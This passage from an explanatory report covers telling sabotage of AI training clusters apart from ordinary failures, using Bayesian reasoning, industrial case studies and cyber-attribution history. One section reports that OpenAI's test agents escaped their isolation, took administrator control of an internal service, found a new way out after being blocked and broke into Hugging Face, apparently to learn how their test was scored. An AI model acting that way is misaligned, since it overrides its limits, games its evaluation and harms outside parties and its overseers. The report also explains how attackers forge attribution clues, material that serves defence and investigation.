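The repeat calculation should run on a separate system, with its own network, administrator accounts and clean copy of the software, so that malware like fast16 can't spread to it. This system can be fairly small. Each of Llama 3's 128 copies ran on 128 GPUs, so a separate group of 128 GPUs, or 0.8 percent of the cluster, could have repeated one copy's share of any chosen step. The group would need the same type of chip to produce exactly matching results.

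Failed parts are worth keeping even if they pass the vendor's tests, because those tests can miss real faults. Lei and colleagues ran thorough vendor tests on eight machines known to have produced silent errors, and the tests identified only two. These were unusually hard cases, since all eight had passed stress tests before entering the cluster. Even so, a "no fault found" result is a poor reason to suspect sabotage. Before cutting the power, technicians should copy the memory, firmware and local logs where possible. They should also record who handles the part afterwards.

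Finally, security staff should help review failures. Idaho National Laboratory's study of the refinery names IT and cybersecurity staff as the people who might have noticed the first traces of the intrusion. Security staff could concentrate on failures that have no established cause, keep returning after repairs, or involve an unrecorded change or a gap in the logs. Some of these reviews should be small and confidential, since an insider who caused the failures might otherwise take part.

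## How should uncertain evidence be weighed?

Altered firmware, missing logs and badly timed logins can occur with ordinary failures as well as with sabotage. An investigator who finds one of them needs to know how much it raises the probability of sabotage, and how high that probability must be to justify stopping the run.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest when written with odds:

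odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there was sabotage than if there was not.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 interruptions is deliberate, so the odds of sabotage start at 1 to 999. Investigators then find unapproved firmware on a failed machine. If such firmware is found in half of all sabotage cases and in 1 percent of ordinary failures, the likelihood ratio is 50. The odds of sabotage are now 50 to 999, a probability of only about 5 percent.

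The probability of sabotage stays low even when unapproved firmware is found, because ordinary interruptions far outnumber deliberate ones. Among 100,000 interruptions, 100 would be deliberate and 99,900 ordinary. Unapproved firmware would turn up in 50 of the deliberate ones and 999 of the ordinary ones, so only about 5% of the interruptions with unapproved firmware would be deliberate.

Suppose the investigators also find a gap in the machine's logs, a sign as strong as the first and independent of it. The gap would appear in 25 of the 50 remaining sabotage cases and in about 10 of the 999 ordinary ones, so the probability of sabotage rises to about 71 percent.

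A careful attacker can make both signs much weaker evidence of sabotage. If the attacker usually restores the approved firmware and leaves the logs intact, each sign might appear in only 2 percent of sabotage cases, and each likelihood ratio would fall to 2. If an investigator then found both signs, the odds of sabotage would be 4 to 999, a probability of about 0.4 percent.

### Why the answer is fragile

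The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 is a guess about what an adversary intends to do, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Share of interruptions that are deliberate | One sign, ratio 50 | Two signs, ratio 50 each | Two signs, ratio 2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 34% | 96% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8% | 71% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 20% | 0.04% |

Operators can't take this share from another cluster either. If 1 in 1,000 interruptions were deliberate, Meta's 32,000-GPU job would have one about every 109 days at the failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues report, and a 100,000-GPU cluster that failed every 18 minutes would have one every 12 or 13 days. The larger cluster would not attract almost nine times as many attacks just because it is three times the size. It is better to estimate how many attacks to expect in a year and divide by the expected number of interruptions.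 That estimate should change with events, such as a diplomatic crisis or the discovery of an earlier attack on the same cluster.

The jump from 5 to 71 percent also requires the two signs to be independent, and they rarely are. A technician who rushes a repair may install old firmware and forget to turn logging back on. If half of the ordinary failures with unapproved firmware also have a log gap, the gap is as common after failure as after sabotage, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of sabotage stays at 5 percent. If a tenth of them have a gap, the ratio is 5 and the probability rises to 20 percent. The investigator therefore has to estimate how common the second sign is among cases that already show the first.

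Machines in a training cluster wait for each other, so one fault can set off a thousand timeout alarms. Together, those alarms may be no more informative than a single alarm.

The third difficulty is that the adversary chooses what evidence to leave, which affects how to weigh clean results as well as suspicious ones. If half of all saboteurs left unapproved firmware behind, finding only approved firmware would roughly halve the odds of sabotage. If only 2 percent did, the same finding would lower the odds by about 1 percent, so a clean check would be almost no evidence against a careful attacker.

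Some evidence is harder for an attacker to control. Idaho National Laboratory's *Methodology for Cybersecurity in Operational Technology Environments* (2021) argues that attackers can easily change details such as the files they leave behind, but can hardly hide a whole chain of related actions. This argument is more convincing when the attacker is an outsider, who has to break in and move between machines, than when the attacker is an insider whose daily work already includes most of those actions.

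### When to act

Even a perfectly calculated probability doesn't tell the operator what to do, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let p be the probability of sabotage and C_false the cost of responding to an ordinary failure as if it were an attack. C_miss is the extra loss from ignoring a real attack instead of responding to it. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, while ignoring the failure has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Responding is cheaper when

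p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose the response is to halt the run for a full inspection. If a false alarm wastes 2 days and a missed attack loses 30, halting is worthwhile when the probability of sabotage is above 2/32, or about 6 percent. In the example, one strong sign leaves the probability just below that threshold, and two independent signs raise it far above.

How probable sabotage must be to justify halting training depends on the kind of attack. If the suspected attack crashed the job once and lost three hours of training, a two-day halt would make sense only if the probability of sabotage were above 94 percent. If the suspected attack is quietly damaging months of checkpoints, a very small probability may be enough.

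People who can't agree on the starting probability can still use the formula by working backwards from the threshold for halting to the starting odds that would justify it. A 6 percent threshold means odds of 1 to 15. Two independent signs with ratios of 50 each multiply the odds by 2,500, so halting is justified if the starting odds were better than 1 to 37,500. People who disagree about whether sabotage causes one interruption in 500 or one in 5,000 would still agree to halt. With only one sign, the starting odds would have to be better than 1 to 750, so the same people would disagree about halting.

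There are usually options other than halting, such as examining the login records. Suppose this check takes the equivalent of one hour of training, including time spent on false leads, and catches half of all attacks. If catching an attack saves 30 days, the check saves an average of 15 days, or 360 hours, when there is an attack. It is therefore worth making whenever the probability of sabotage exceeds 1 in 360, or about 0.3 percent, which is less than a twentieth of the threshold for a halt.

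After one strong sign, when the probability is about 5 percent, the expected losses are:

- **Ignore it:** 34 hours.
- **Halt at once:** 46 hours.
- **Check the logins first, and halt only if they look suspicious:** 18 hours.

Engineers already use this approach for ordinary faults. *Plumbline* (2026) describes an AI agent that traces the cause of a failed training job. At each stage, the agent chooses the least resource-intensive test that could reject its current hypothesis. For example, it might repeat one operation on an ordinary processor before anyone reruns the whole job.

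Even a quick check is worth running only if it has a reasonable chance of catching the attacker. If the login check caught 2 percent of attacks instead of half, the probability of sabotage needed to justify it would rise to about 7 percent, which is higher than the threshold for a halt. When a careful attacker leaves only two weak signs, the resulting 0.4 percent probability of sabotage can justify another hour of work, but only on records that the attacker probably couldn't clean up.

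An operator also has reason to keep the exact rule secret. An attacker who knew which two signs trigger a halt could plant both on a healthy machine and delay the victim by two days without damaging anything.

### Formal models

Researchers have tried this kind of calculation for industrial plants. Most use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and symptoms in which each link has a probability. When someone enters an observation, a program updates the probability of every cause. Unlike simple multiplication of likelihood ratios, the network can account for symptoms that depend on each other.

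The best-developed example comes from CyOTE, a US Department of Energy program that Idaho National Laboratory helped create. Its 2021 methodology treats ordinary failure as the default explanation. Staff investigate an anomaly until they can choose between routine maintenance and a cyberattack response. Idaho National Laboratory suggests that three or more attack techniques may be compelling evidence if they fit together and nothing else contradicts them. It lets each company set the threshold but recommends doing so in advance instead of "in the heat of the moment."

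*Development of a Bayesian Network to Model Malicious Cyber-Activity* (Maccarone, Buede and colleagues, 2022) describes a 53-node network to support that decision. The top nodes represent the phases of an attack, from first access to final damage. The nodes below them represent attackers' aims and techniques, taken from the public MITRE ATT&CK catalog, and the bottom nodes represent signs that staff might observe. Experts estimated how often each sign appears in normal operation and how probable it is when an attacker uses the relevant technique. The ratio of these two estimates is a likelihood ratio. The researchers also used past attacks to estimate how often attackers use each technique.

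One test of the network used EKANS, ransomware that disrupted the carmaker Honda in 2020, and 21 signs of the attack from public reports. The early signs gave only limited evidence that the attack had reached its late phase, and little more appeared until the ransomware began stopping systems. The network also showed where further investigation would have helped. Based on three of the signs, the chance that the attacker was using a stolen account was about even. Collecting two more records, of configuration changes and of requests for higher privileges, would have made it almost certain.

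*Identifying Adversarial Cyber-Activity in Operational Technology Environments Using Bayesian Networks* later applied the network to the ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline and to an attack on a ThyssenKrupp blast furnace. In Idaho National Laboratory's 2022 case study of the Saudi refinery, signs of the first four techniques were enough to make the early phase of an attack "very likely". By 2024 the tool was called the Bayesian Attack Model, and its developers had applied it to 27 historical cases, according to Honas (2024) in *Bayesian Attack Model (BAM)*.

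All 27 were cyberattacks, so a program that always answered "attack" would have got every one right. They can show how early the network might have recognized an attack, but not how often it would mistake an ordinary failure for one.

*Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures* (Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues, 2021) considers a Dutch floodgate whose sensor reports the wrong water level. Whether the cause is an attack or a technical failure matters because replacing the sensor fixes a defect but doesn't keep an attacker out.

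Their network has eight background conditions. Five, such as easy physical access and outdated firmware, make an attack more likely to be the cause. The other three, such as poor maintenance, make a technical failure more likely. Nine test results then help distinguish between the two, including whether a second sensor gives the same wrong reading and whether cleaning the first one fixes the problem. The researchers had no data on real attacks. Water-sector experts told them that there had been few or none and that the details were confidential. The researchers instead averaged probability estimates from ten experts. A mathematical shortcut reduced the number of estimates needed for the central question from 256 to nine.

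If all five conditions that favor an attack are present and the other three are absent, the network puts the probability of an attack at 97 percent before anyone has run a test. That figure looks much too high, because the conditions show that an attack would be easy, not that anyone attempted one, and a well-maintained sensor can fail for reasons missing from the list. The experts were told to assume a "substantial" threat, which may explain part of the figure, but 97 percent is hard to reconcile with a sector that had seen hardly any attacks.

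Chockalingam and colleagues tested the network on two scenarios they had written. In one, the sensor was dirty and worked again after cleaning, and the network favored a technical failure. In the other, the sensor was clean and easy to reach and a second sensor was also wrong, and the network favored an attack. These scenarios show that the network behaves as intended, but the researchers had no floodgate or test installation on which to check whether its answers were correct. They left open how much confidence an operator should have in those answers.

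Small errors in the inputs can change which cause a network ranks highest. In *Bayesian Network-based Reasoning for Assisting the Differentiation between Cyberattacks and Undetected Faults*, Ahsan, Zhu and Liu tested a more recent network on four incidents in a simulated energy system, and it ranked the true cause highest each time. In the first incident, it gave an ordinary fault, the true cause, a probability of 78 percent and falsified data 55 percent. (The network scores each cause separately, so the figures can add up to more than 100.) When the researchers lowered a few of the experts' probabilities, mostly from 0.9 to 0.7, the two causes tied at 51 percent. When they instead treated one piece of evidence as uncertain, falsified data ranked higher, at 55 percent to the fault's 52.

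### What training clusters lack

There seems to be no published equivalent for training clusters, whose diagnostic systems look for faults. *CCL-D* sorts slow and frozen jobs into six categories by probable cause, and *L4* (2025) searches the logs of failed jobs for causes such as broken hardware or incompatible software. Meta's Fault Analyzer, described in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), locates faulty machines, and the paper's two examples are a hardware failure and a problem in the model's code. Wan and colleagues explain that ByteDance's recovery system assumes an unknown fault, such as silent data corruption, when neither restarting nor reverting to older code helps.

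A training cluster would nevertheless suit such a model better than a floodgate would, because clusters fail so often. Operators could count how many ordinary interruptions come with a log gap or unapproved firmware instead of asking experts to guess. If none of the 678 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job had shown a particular sign, that sign would probably occur in fewer than 0.5 percent of ordinary failures, by a standard statistical rule. Some of the interruptions might have been undetected sabotage, but a few such cases would hardly change the estimate.

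The other half of the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence given sabotage, is harder to measure because there are almost no known attacks to count. Chockalingam and colleagues suggest learning from exercises in which one team attacks a test system and another defends it. An AI company could do the same by asking trusted staff to sabotage small training jobs while others investigate. This would measure only the traces those staff leave, and a foreign intelligence service might leave fewer.

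### Engineers and security staff

An engineer who considers only faults has in effect set the starting probability of sabotage to zero. No evidence can then raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The refinery's engineers made roughly this mistake in June 2017 when they settled on mechanical failure as the explanation.

Security staff are prone to the opposite error. They know what attackers do, so they can easily see how a strange event fits an attack, but they may forget to ask how often such events happen without one.

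An employee's mistake may have been taken for an attack at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida. On February 5, 2021, an employee saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, go from 100 to 11,000 parts per million, and quickly put it back. The county sheriff said publicly that it looked like the work of "a bad actor", and officials in Washington cited the case for years as a reason to spend more on cybersecurity. But CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that the FBI later said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. The former city manager, Al Braithwaite, said the employee who reported the change had probably caused it by mistake. In Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023), he called it a "non-event" that took two minutes to resolve, and said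 law enforcement and the media "ran with it."

The FBI's statement doesn't rule out an attack, and Braithwaite had an interest in playing one down. But CyberScoop reports that the Water Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an industry body, suggested early on that someone might have made an innocent mistake, meaning to enter 110 or 111 and failing to delete the extra zeros.

CyOTE's 2021 methodology, published before these doubts became public, uses Oldsmar as its first worked example and treats it as an attack. It identifies four techniques in sequence, one more than its guideline for compelling evidence. They include using a valid account, connecting remotely and operating the plant through its normal control screen. An authorized employee who logged in from home and mistyped a number would have done all three. The techniques fit that mistake as well as they fit an attack, so finding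 them together is weak evidence of an attack.

Idaho National Laboratory recommends investigating with small teams of operators, technicians and security analysts from different departments. It considers an anomaly worth pursuing when no single expert can fully explain it with their own department's data. *Bayesian Attack Model (BAM) User Story* (Maccarone, Valme and Anaya, 2025) describes the later version of the tool, which applies the same idea by having engineers, support staff and security staff all record anomalies. For each anomaly, they can enter how often it normally occurs and how probable it would be during an attack. Analysts see a warning when the combined probability passes a threshold they have chosen.

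Teams that mix engineers and security staff are useful because each group tends to know a different one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. For example, engineers know how often a healthy cluster has mismatched firmware, and security staff know how often intruders leave it behind. They should probably write down their estimates before discussing them, as Chockalingam's experts did to avoid influencing one another.

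## Once an act looks deliberate, how is its author identified?

An operator who concludes that a failure was deliberate still has to find out who caused it. Altered firmware can prove tampering without showing who did it, and the technician who installed it may have been working for somebody else.

### From the machine to the government

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, treat attribution as a way of reducing uncertainty on three levels. On the technical level, investigators establish how the attack happened. On the operational level, they consider what sort of attacker could have carried it out. On the strategic or political level, senior analysts and officials judge who was responsible and why.

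| Level | Main question | Typical evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | How did the attack work? | Altered files, login records, network traffic, the attacker's mistakes | The victim and its security contractors |
| Operational | What did the attacker need to know and have? | Knowledge of the target, signs of testing, links to earlier attacks | Security companies and intelligence agencies |
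| Political | Who wanted this, and why? | Intercepted messages, human sources, knowledge of a rival's aims | Mainly governments |

Technical clues can lead to particular people. When the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, the indictment described control servers that stopped working at lunchtime, overnight and on weekends, Shanghai time. That year a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced a hacker's username to a named man, then used photographs in the man's online album to find the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Working hours are easy to fake, so investigators mostly use them to support conclusions based on other evidence.

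Operational analysis narrows the list of suspects to those capable of the attack. Stuxnet's developers had to test it on the same type of centrifuge that Iran used, which few governments and probably no private group could have done. Someone who wanted to corrupt a large training run without disturbing its loss curve might likewise need a similar cluster to practice on, though an employee could practice on the real one. Rid and Buchanan advise suspecting insiders more when an attack required knowledge that outsiders would struggle to get. They also note that insiders caused most of the few known cases of successful, intentional sabotage of industrial control systems.

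Uncertainty usually grows as investigators move from technical questions to political ones. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that a failure was deliberate. If it was, they are 80 percent sure which group did it, and if that group did it, they are 70 percent sure that a particular government gave the order. The probability that the government ordered the group to attack is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent, even though the investigators are fairly confident at each step.

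Evidence from the political level can also help with the technical work. An intelligence agency might intercept a message about a planned attack, which would give investigators more reason to suspect sabotage in the next strange failure. In Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American government computers that came to light in 1998, investigators started with digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspected buildings. With this combined evidence, they could attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

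Rid and Buchanan conclude that attackers cannot expect to do serious harm and stay anonymous, because they reliably make mistakes. But nearly all of their evidence comes from published company reports, and the most convincing evidence exists because an attacker made a mistake. Attackers who made no mistakes would not appear in those reports. Rid and Buchanan also point out that victims often don't investigate an intrusion that caused no obvious damage. Sabotage that resembles failure can escape investigation even when the damage is obvious, because the victim already has an explanation for it.

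### Three sources of deniability

An attacker can benefit from doubt about whether there was an attack, who carried it out, or who ordered it. A drone strike leaves room for only the last two doubts. Sabotage that resembles ordinary failure also allows the first, and while that doubt lasts, nobody asks the attacker for a denial. Doubt about whether there was an attack can also disappear suddenly, as it did at ByteDance when a colleague found the intern's files.

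Doubt about who gave the order can remain after a conviction, as it did in the Fitburg case. States create this doubt on purpose when they act through proxies. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) explain in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* that a sponsor can say the group acted against its wishes, and outsiders rarely know how closely the sponsor controls the group.

The political scientist Michael Poznansky distinguishes two meanings of plausible deniability. One is a state's ability to hide its role in an operation from other countries. The other is a leader's ability to avoid blame for the operation, even if the state's role becomes known. According to *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2026), Poznansky lists three threats to a state's deniability: leaks, rival intelligence services, and information and communication technology.

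All three threats involve direct evidence. Joseph and Malis argue that observers also judge whether a government was responsible by what it wanted, what it could do, and how likely the outcome was without its help. A government can therefore lower suspicion by offering another explanation for the outcome. Their examples are public measures, such as economic pressure, that governments took alongside a secret operation.

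Long delays in AI training also happen by accident, so an attacker does not have to create an innocent explanation. Suppose an observer thinks there was a 10 percent chance that a rival would try sabotage and an 80 percent chance that sabotage would cause a long delay. Seeing a long delay raises the probability of sabotage to 47 percent if a tenth of unsabotaged runs have one, but to only 15 percent if half do.

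States sometimes deny operations even when nobody believes them. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that scholars have confused whether people can see who was behind an operation with whether the government admits it. British officials had separated the two by 1964. They called an operation "untraceable" if others would not suspect Britain or at least could not prove its role. A "deniable" operation could leave arguable evidence of British involvement, as long as ministers thought they could still deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. Britain's secret war in Yemen was deniable in this sense. Egypt's President Nasser, whose interests it was attacking, knew enough about it to send the people running it a Christmas card.

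An unconvincing denial can still be useful because an admission would invite condemnation and retaliation. Without an admission, the other side can let the matter drop. In February 2018, dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria, and Cormac and Aldrich think the lack of official acknowledgement helped defuse a possible crisis. Ambiguity can also slow an alliance such as NATO, whose members have to agree on a response. But Cormac and Aldrich accept that some operations may still be unknown, so these examples don't show how often states keep their role secret.

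Sukin and Hedgecock distinguish deniability from uncertainty, since a victim can be sure who attacked even while the attacker denies it or says nothing. Israel stayed silent for more than a decade about its 2007 strike on a Syrian nuclear facility. An investigator shouldn't treat a denial as evidence of innocence, or expect good evidence to produce a confession.

### How planted evidence misled analysts

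An attacker can also create doubt by framing someone else. On February 9, 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went offline, so visitors could not print tickets, and the wireless network failed for reporters at the ceremony. The malware was clearly built to cause damage, but its code pointed to several possible authors.

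Talos, Cisco's security research group, reviewed the clues. Like malware from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, the program erased only the first 4,096 bytes of large files. Another company found that the program shared 18.5 percent of its code with a tool used by the group APT3. Its function for making encryption keys had previously appeared only in malware from another group, APT10. Other features resembled those of NotPetya, malware that had spread around the world in 2017.

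Most of these clues were weaker than they looked. APT3's tool was based on a free program anyone could download, and researchers had already published descriptions of the Lazarus file-erasing method. Talos said many people had still been quick to blame particular groups.

Olympic Destroyer's file-erasing component contained a clue that seemed much stronger. Programs built with Microsoft's standard tools usually contain a hidden list of the tools that produced them. Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky, reported that the component's list was identical to one in a Lazarus program. The match suggested that the same people had built both on the same system.

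Kaspersky's researchers then compared the list with the program itself. According to the list, the program was built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's software. But the program referred to a component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and its startup code came from Visual Studio 2010. The attackers must have copied the list from a Lazarus program.

The researchers later found another version of the malware with a genuine list. If its timestamp is right, the attackers built it less than two hours after they struck hotels in Pyeongchang. They had also removed a one-hour delay before the computers shut down. Securelist suggests that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge the list.

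Kaspersky's accounts differ on how close the forgery came to working. Its announcement says the researchers preliminarily concluded that Lazarus was responsible, then reconsidered because the motive and some of the methods did not fit. Securelist says the match felt like a false flag from the beginning. In both accounts, the researchers checked the strongest clue against the rest of the program before naming anyone.

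Showing that the evidence was forged did not reveal who had forged it. A Kaspersky researcher quoted by SBS, an Australian broadcaster, was certain that the attackers had planted the list but did not know who they were. More than two and a half years after the attack, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced charges against six Russian military intelligence officers and accused two of them of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. According to the law firm blog Alston Privacy, the indictment also alleged that the hackers had written the code to look like the work of Lazarus.

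A perfect match with a known group would be almost conclusive if forgery were impossible. Its likelihood ratio is much lower when forgery is possible, because a competent forger would try to produce the same match. In a training cluster, the easiest evidence to forge may be a login from a colleague's account. An investigator could compare the login with records that the forger would have to alter separately, such as building entry logs or the colleague's activity on another system.

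### An intrusion that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They came from OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI's technical report and Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, give the main dates:

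- **July 11–13:** The agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. It said that autonomous AI agents were responsible but that it did not know which model they used. It also reported the incident to law enforcement.
- **July 19:** OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems.
- **July 20:** OpenAI concluded that this activity was probably connected with the intrusion and told Hugging Face.
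- **July 21:** OpenAI publicly said that its models were responsible.

The public learned who was responsible five days after the first disclosure, much faster than with Olympic Destroyer. The answer came from records that OpenAI held and chose to share, rather than from Hugging Face tracing the agents through its own logs. A hostile government would probably not share such records.

Hugging Face also had trouble analyzing the evidence. According to Willison, it first gave its logs to commercial AI models, but their safety systems blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. A company that plans to use AI in an investigation should probably test beforehand whether the model will analyze such logs.

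The agents' actions were purposeful but no person had ordered them, so it would have been wrong to ask whether the incident was an accident or an attack. From Hugging Face's side it was clearly an attack, because the agents had used exposed credentials and unknown software flaws to enter systems without permission. From OpenAI's side it was an accident, since no employee had told the agents to attack Hugging Face and the company had tried to keep them offline.

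The agents' purpose is less certain than their role. OpenAI's first public statement said they were trying to get the solutions to their test. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. Neither explanation involves a wish to harm Hugging Face.

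An earlier incident looked even more like an ordinary failure. Late on July 4, a shared software service inside OpenAI's research network became unavailable. OpenAI found that heavy activity by agents had caused the outage, and that agents had also taken administrator-level control of the service. Nobody had meant to shut it down, so this was not sabotage, but just repairing the service would have left the intrusion undiscovered. The safety controllers at the Saudi refinery had also failed as a by-product of an intrusion.

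A week before the July 4 outage, OpenAI staff linked an alert to a cyberattack test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI investigated the outage, blocked the access the agents had used and restarted the tests on July 7. The agents found another way out the next day. OpenAI now acknowledges that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

Companies that run AI agents on their research networks therefore need to consider their own agents as a possible cause of strange failures, alongside faulty parts, employees and outsiders. If an agent did it, asking who gave the order may not identify anyone, but investigators can still ask who set its task, who was responsible for containing it and who saw the warnings. California's lawsuit against OpenAI takes this approach by alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California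 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

### Companies have the logs, governments have the intelligence

In a suspected sabotage of a training run, the company has the failed machines, the logs and the employees who know what normal operation looks like, while a government may have an intercepted order or a source inside a foreign agency. Rid and Buchanan think that only states can gather enough kinds of evidence to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high confidence, but they found that companies, not governments, had published the most useful and detailed attribution reports.

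The two kinds of evidence are hard to combine. Talos notes that organizations with intercepts or human sources may be the least likely to share them, because sharing could reveal how they collect intelligence. An agency might tell a company which country it suspects without saying why, leaving the company unable to judge the claim. The company may be equally reluctant to hand over logs that reveal how it trains its models. An agency that receives the logs still needs the company's engineers to explain which failures are unusual.

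A company may also have good reasons to say nothing in public. Sukin and Hedgecock point out that victims of cyberattacks often cannot publish their proof, because it would draw attention to weaknesses they haven't fixed or show how they detected the attacker. Publicity also warns the attacker. When Kaspersky exposed a Spanish-language espionage operation in 2014, its operators dismantled it within an hour. If the suspect is an employee, an early announcement could ruin an innocent person's reputation or give a guilty one time to delete files.

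Naming a state as the attacker can create new problems. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on hacking by a Chinese military unit. The next month, according to Rid and Buchanan, prolonged attacks from China nearly overwhelmed Mandiant's websites. An AI company would also have commercial worries, since customers might ask whether the saboteur had damaged the finished model.

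But if every victim stays silent, other companies won't know what to look for. Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing details also improves attribution, because outsiders can add evidence and correct mistakes. They cite Stuxnet, which different companies and research institutes worked out in parts. The U.S. Department of Justice thanked Google, Cisco's Talos group and several foreign governments for their help with the Russian case. A company can get some of this benefit without naming a culprit. Hugging Face publicly described its intrusion while it still didn't know who was behind it.

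### How much proof each response needs

A company can usually dismiss an employee or cut off a contractor's access by showing that the person broke its rules, without proving that they caused every failure. ByteDance, for example, could dismiss its intern without settling how long the interference had lasted. Recovering the full cost of the damage requires much more evidence.

Prosecutors have to prove that a particular person committed a particular offence. In the United States the standard is proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the six Russian officers are presumed innocent until prosecutors meet it. Talos says that analysts of cyberattacks rarely have enough evidence for a conviction. Even good evidence can't lead to a conviction if the court has no jurisdiction, which was the first obstacle in the Eagle S case.

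A government that makes a public accusation has to convince allies and a skeptical public, though not a judge. Rid and Buchanan recommend publishing details and stating how confident the analysts are, since an accusation is more believable when the government admits its limits. Governments may act at different times on the same case. CERT-EU's *US DoJ indicts Russia’s Sandworm threat actor* (2020) notes that the European Union imposed sanctions on the Russian unit in July 2020, three months before the American charges.

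Governments have no agreed threshold of certainty for retaliation, and Rid and Buchanan say that they decide for themselves when attribution is good enough. The threshold formula for halting a training run can be applied here too. Suppose a government thinks that striking an innocent country would be ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go unpunished. It should then retaliate only if it is more than 10/11, or about 91 percent, sure that it has identified the right country. The investigators in the earlier example were 50 percent sure which government gave the order, which is well below that threshold.

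Different responses to sabotage require proof about different people. A company can dismiss the employee who altered the firmware without knowing who paid for it. A government that wants to retaliate has to know which state gave the order, and it might learn that from an intercepted message without finding out who altered the firmware.

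## How does the ambiguity change what the victim does?

A victim often has to respond before it knows who attacked, or even whether anyone did. Its best response depends on the cause and on what other governments will do next.

### Five possible responses

After a suspicious failure, a company and its government have roughly five options.

| Response | If it was sabotage | If it was an ordinary failure |
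|---|---|---|
| Repair and continue | Training resumes, but the attacker may still have access | The cheapest response, and the right one |
| Investigate quietly | May reveal the attacker's methods without warning them | Costs some staff time and keeps a few servers out of use |
| Halt and rebuild | Probably removes an outside attacker, but not an insider | Wastes days of training |
| Accuse publicly | Warns other companies and may win allies' support, but shows the attacker what the victim knows | Damages the accuser's credibility and may start a crisis |
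| Retaliate | May deter the next attack or provoke a worse one | Amounts to an unprovoked attack on another country |

The company can combine the first two options by setting the suspect server aside for later study. This is usually a good first step because it leaves the other options open. After a quiet investigation, the company can still halt the run and its government can still accuse someone, whereas an accusation is hard to withdraw and a military strike is irreversible.

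Halting and rebuilding means reinstalling the software from trusted copies, resetting accounts and returning to a checkpoint from before the suspected attack. It works only if those copies and that checkpoint are clean. If an attacker altered the approved software months ago, engineers will reinstall the altered version.

Even a quiet investigation can mistake a harmless event for an attack. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) gives an example from 2018, when the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack. An AI company that stages practice sabotage should make sure someone in authority can identify the exercise before anyone calls the government.

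### The cost of suspicion

The United States and Israel disguised Stuxnet, their cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment program, as equipment trouble. According to Zetter's Zero Day, a Dutch mole installed it on machines in Iran in the fall of 2007. The malware raised the pressure inside centrifuges and made them spin out of control, while showing operators false, normal-looking data. Its makers wanted the damage to be gradual so that engineers could not pinpoint the problem. The disguise worked for about three years. Baliga and colleagues report that the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage.

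Stuxnet came to light only after it spread to computers outside the enrichment plant at Natanz and made them crash. Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day* says the plant's engineers then lost confidence in their computers and equipment, and began to suspect sabotage whenever something went wrong. It doesn't say how much time they lost this way, and there seems to be no public estimate. Even with the plant's records, it would be hard to separate the delay caused by distrust from that caused by broken centrifuges.

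By a rough calculation, investigating possible sabotage could take more time from a training run than the sabotage itself. If a run like Llama 3's had 12 unexplained interruptions a week, and engineers halted the whole cluster for an hour to investigate each one, they would lose about 93 hours over 54 days. A saboteur who caused a tenth more crashes, about the most that would escape notice, would take only about five hours from the same run.

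Setting aside only the suspect servers for a week each would reduce the training time lost to investigations to the equivalent of about eight hours over the whole run. Investigating is also more worthwhile if the saboteur is damaging checkpoints instead of causing crashes, because damaged checkpoints could mean losing a month of training, far more than the 93 hours of investigation.

Suspecting an insider can also do harm that is hard to measure. Managers may restrict access and require a second person to approve every change, which slows down innocent engineers too. Colleagues may stop sharing information about faults in case one of their coworkers is causing them.

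Suspicion is sometimes warranted. The Iranian engineers were right that someone had tampered with their machines, and more suspicion at the Saudi refinery in June 2017 might have prevented the second shutdown. A company can waste less effort on suspicion if it has a quick way to rule out tampering, such as repeating a calculation on a separate system that the attacker can't reach. Without one, its engineers may keep distrusting the cluster long after an attack has ended.

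### When several rivals could be responsible

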